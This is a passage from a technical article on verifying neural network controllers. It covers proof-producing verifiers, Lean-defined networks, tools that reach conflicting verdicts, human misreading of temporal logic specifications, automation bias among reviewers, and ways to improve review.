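Specialised network verifiers are probably more reliable on the problems they are built for, but they also have bugs. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples that the usual searches miss, and used these networks to expose bugs in established verifiers.

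### Verifiers that produce proofs

Anyone can check a "falsified" verdict by running the counterexample, but they can check a "verified" verdict only if the tool outputs a proof that no counterexample exists.

To prove that the toy loop's next state is at most 0.6, the verifier splits the interval at x = 0. The next state is 0.5x in both halves, so a violation would need 0.5x > 0.6. For the upper half, the proof lists the constraint x ≤ 1 and the multiplier 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, which contradicts the violation. For the lower half, the proof lists x ≤ 0 and the same multiplier, which gives 0.5x ≤ 0, also a contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that the two halves cover the interval and that each multiplication gives a contradiction. It can do this with exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

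When a set of linear constraints has no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some multipliers combine the constraints into a contradiction, which proves that there is no solution. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added such proofs to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced a proof in almost all cases, with little extra time. The proof needs an entry for every branch, however, so a long branch and bound search produces a long proof.

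Cao and colleagues have independent proofs for only some of their certificate conditions. They accept an SMT solver's "unsat" result, which means that no counterexample exists, without checking it separately. One of their solvers, dReal, can also return "δ-sat", which is easy to mistake for a counterexample. It means that a slightly weakened version of the question has a solution, so it doesn't show whether the original condition holds. In the toy loop, no x in [−1, 1] satisfies 0.5x > 0.5. But x = 1 satisfies 0.5x > 0.499, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the solver may return "δ-sat" although the original condition holds.

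### Networks defined in Lean

A checked proof can still be about the wrong network. Engineers usually export a trained network to a file, which the verifier reads. The export may change how the network pads an image or which axis of a table it treats as the batch, and the verifier will then prove something about a network that differs from the one in use.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the network once, inside Lean, and running, training and verifying that same graph of operations. An outside tool may still search for bounds, but Lean recomputes or checks them step by step before accepting them. The table shows the results for 30 robustness questions about networks that recognise handwritten digits.

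| Method | Proved | Seconds | Checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 0 | 6.1 | yes |
| Linear bounds | 6 | 22.6 | yes |
| Linear bounds with adjusted slopes | 6 | 14.2 | yes |
| External α-CROWN, ordinary processor | 13 | 8.4 | no |
| External α-CROWN, graphics processor | 13 | 7.7 | no |

The external tool proved more than twice as many, but its answers count as TorchLean results only after the checker has replayed them. Even the checked results rest on an assumption, because they used Lean's fast floating-point numbers, which Lean's trusted kernel cannot reason about.

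TorchLean also contains an exact, bit-by-bit model of single-precision arithmetic. In an experiment with a neural controller and a Lyapunov function, one small round of searching for violations took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the exact model, 80,000 times as long. George and colleagues also bounded the loss in that experiment over a small box of states and got an upper limit of about 0.187. Because a positive loss marks a possible violation, this limit does not prove the Lyapunov conditions on the box.

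Checking finished bounds can be fast. For a simple linear classifier, the check took 0.03 milliseconds per image and confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 test images. It is probably sensible to let a fast, untrusted tool do the search and keep Lean for the check. On the digit networks, the gap between 6 and 13 shows how much of that work remained.

### One controller, two verdicts

Two correct tools can also disagree because they analyse different models. In the toy loop, a controller that computes u = −0.5x once and holds it for one second takes the state from 1 to 0.5. If the controller updates u continuously, its push weakens as the state shrinks, and the state after one second is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. A requirement that the state be at most 0.55 after one second therefore holds for the sampled controller and fails for the continuous one. With u = −2.5x, the continuous controller ends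 closer to zero, at about 0.08, while the sampled one sends the state to −1.5.

The inverted pendulum in the 2026 competition behaves like the first case. It starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175 and must stay between 0 and 1 from half a second onwards. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

| Tool | Controller's action | Verdict | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
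| CORA | held between samples | verified | 4.1 |
| CROWN-Reach | held between samples | verified | 0.6 |
| JuliaReach | held between samples | verified | 4.1 |
| immrax | continuous | falsified | 0.03 |

If the controller acts continuously, a run from the upper corner of the initial set does not get below 1 in time. The three "verified" verdicts are the relevant ones for a digital controller that holds its output as specified. But the two models differ little at 20 decisions a second, so the controller probably meets its deadline only narrowly. An engineer should know this before running the controller on hardware whose timing varies.

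The conflicting verdicts for immrax on the rigid-body benchmark, mentioned earlier, are harder to interpret. The competition report's closing discussion names this benchmark and the pendulum as cases where continuous action can change the outcome, which favours the table's "falsified". But the report's text describes a counterexample only for the pendulum, and the other three tools verified the sampled version of the rigid-body benchmark. The benchmark's own description is also unclear, because it says that the system should not reach the unsafe set and then that the aim is to show "that the above specification does not hold". Until someone reruns the published code to settle the matter, immrax's result can't be cited as either a proof or a counterexample.

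The description of the vertical collision avoidance benchmark contains mistakes. It gives the climb advisories as 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, but the real system uses feet per minute. The text says that the time to the encounter falls by one every second, but the equation adds one. These mistakes probably changed no verdict, since each team writes its own code. But they remained in a report with 13 authors, most of them experts in verification, and a prover given the wrong unit would not have detected the error.

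### Can people tell what a specification allows?

Temporal logic is the usual language for requirements about sequences of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numbers and time limits. In STL, the cruise control requirement reads

G[0,5] (distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × speed),

which means that the inequality holds at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds. Researchers often call such formulas interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made claims of this kind, and found that none had tested them on people other than the authors.

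They then ran their own test with 62 participants. Each participant saw a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with an STL specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. Participants could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could meet it, or that some plan that met it would lose. Each judged 30 cases, after instructions and practice questions with feedback, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

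The average score was 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent.

Participants' answers were mostly right for valid specifications but mostly wrong for specifications that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it.

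This can easily happen with the toy loop. Suppose an engineer wants the state to come within 0.25 of zero and stay there, but writes F(|x| ≤ 0.25), which only requires the state to be in that range at least once. A reviewer thinks of the run 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, sees that it satisfies the formula, and approves. But the formula also permits 0.8, 0.2, 5, where the state leaves the range. The correct formula is FG(|x| ≤ 0.25).

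Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored only slightly higher (rank correlation 0.28). The 13 who knew the field well were very confident, and equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the symbols into English or drawing the formula as a decision tree made no significant difference, although participants preferred the English.

These results may not carry over fully to professional reviewers. All the participants were new to the game, most had no training in logic, and their mistakes could not cause a crash. The specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and real ones can be far longer. But the task is still relevant, because a reviewer of a controller's specification also has to ask what else the formula permits.

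### Misreadings of temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) surveyed students and researchers who had learned LTL. Over several rounds, participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. Researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to the students'.

Participants did fairly well when they read formulas and much worse when they wrote them. *Little Tricky Logic* calls writing perhaps the most important task, because a user needs a correct formula before any tool can help. Common mistakes included leaving out "always" or "eventually" and misunderstanding "until". The formula "x U y" requires y to happen at some point. Some people add "and F y", which is redundant and suggests they believe "x U y" alone allows y never to happen. Their formula is correct, but they might misread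 other formulas that use U. The survey asked some students to work without the software they normally used to check formulas, which may have inflated the error rate.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the judgements about single runs and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but a similar bias. In one round, participants could not reliably recognise runs that violated the formula.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, found that even experts make mistakes with the logic when runs have an end. This matters for controllers because many proofs cover only a few seconds. For example, GF(charging) means that a robot keeps returning to its charger if the run is infinite, but only that it is charging at step 50 if the run has 50 steps.

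Training has not solved the problem so far. A follow-up study, also called *STL* for short (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested active learning, in which people work through problems instead of only reading instructions. Accuracy averaged 65 per cent, but the groups with active learning, with or without feedback, did not differ significantly from the group without it. The training therefore cannot explain why accuracy was higher than the 45 per cent in the earlier study.

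### Deferring to the machine

Proof reviewers usually see a machine's answer before they form their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such an answer even when other evidence contradicts it. No controlled experiment appears to have studied this bias in proof reviewers, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

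| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion.

In a study closer to this subject, *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), undergraduates used ChatGPT to write specifications in the B-method, a formal language for software. ChatGPT did not make their specifications more correct, and students who trusted it less tended to do better. Stronger students may have been more sceptical, so this does not show that scepticism caused the better results.

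The pull towards accepting the machine's answer may be stronger in proof review than in radiology, because a radiologist can look at the image and disagree, while a reviewer who sees "verified" next to a network with 300 neurons can't check the claim by eye. But acceptance is reasonable when a small, well-tested kernel has checked the proof, because the kernel is far less likely to be wrong than the reviewer. Reviewers may wrongly extend their confidence in the proof to things the kernel never examined, such as the units in the plant model or the wording of the requirement. An AI-written explanation of why an open goal is "probably true" deserves much less trust than a checked proof, but it may look equally polished.

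### Does human review close the gap?

The case for human review is that people understand what the machine is for. An aviation engineer who reads "climb at 1,500 feet per second" knows at once that something is wrong. A prover can use such knowledge only if somebody writes it down. Review is the only available check for such errors, though judging from the experiments, reviewers will probably miss many of them.

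A human reviewer may not be able to settle a goal the tools left open. When CORA's reachable set for spacecraft docking grows too large to prove anything, the proof still needs a numerical bound over infinitely many states, which a reviewer can't get by inspecting the network. A good lemma might provide that bound, but then the lemma's proof would settle the goal rather than the reviewer's approval.

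A reviewer's approval can add little evidence that a goal is true. Suppose 90 of 100 open goals are true, and a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. The reviewer then accepts 72 true goals and 6 false ones, so about 92 per cent of the approved goals are true, compared with 90 per cent before review.

| Acceptance rule | True goals accepted | False goals accepted | False share of accepted goals |
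|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| One reviewer | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 57.6 | 3.6 | 5.9% |
| Two reviewers, identical errors | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |

The single reviewer rejects 18 true goals and accepts more than half of the false ones. A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. The bias towards "valid" seems to be widespread, so two reviewers who read the same formula in the same way will often miss the same error. It is better to give them different jobs. For example, one can use the English description to write a separate version of the requirement, and a solver can then look for a run that satisfies one version and violates the other.

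### Better ways to review

Planting errors before a review helps estimate how many real errors the reviewers miss. Suppose someone hides 20 errors in a set of specifications, and the reviewers find 12 of them along with 6 real ones. If the real errors are as hard to spot as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about 60 per cent of them, so about 4 remain. That assumption is doubtful, because people often plant obvious errors. Planted faults can also test automated checks. In the space debris project that Farrell and colleagues describe, runtime monitors detected faults that the developers had injected. The Signal team's test with two old bugs served the same purpose.

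A reviewer who sees an example run can judge that run instead of imagining every run the specification permits. Given F(|x| ≤ 0.25), a solver can return the permitted run 0.8, 0.2, 5, and most engineers would object to it immediately. Ten ordinary runs would only encourage approval, so it would be more useful to search for extreme ones, such as the run that ends furthest from zero. Siu and colleagues recommend showing examples, asking people to choose the valid specification from several rather than approve a single one, and borrowing training methods from auditors, who look for broken rules. They had not tested any of these ideas.

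Machines can also help reviewers find faults. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2022), people who saw a language model's criticisms of a text summary found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working alone. Specifications may be harder to criticise than summaries, but the approach is promising because the model's criticisms encourage reviewers to question a specification rather than approve it.

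For mathematical goals, the best remedy is to have people write proofs and a machine check them, because the kernel will reject a wrong step however confident its author is. People must still check that the statement being proved is the one they intended. Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise a theorem about three-dimensional spaces in *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*. Lean confirmed that the proof has no gaps and uses only the standard axioms, but Liao and colleagues write that people must review the definitions and hypotheses. They also spell out what the theorem leaves out, including any claim that the decomposition is unique. A proof about a controller needs a similar note, stating for example that it covers 5 seconds, assumes that the action stays constant between samples, and measures climb rates in feet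 per second.
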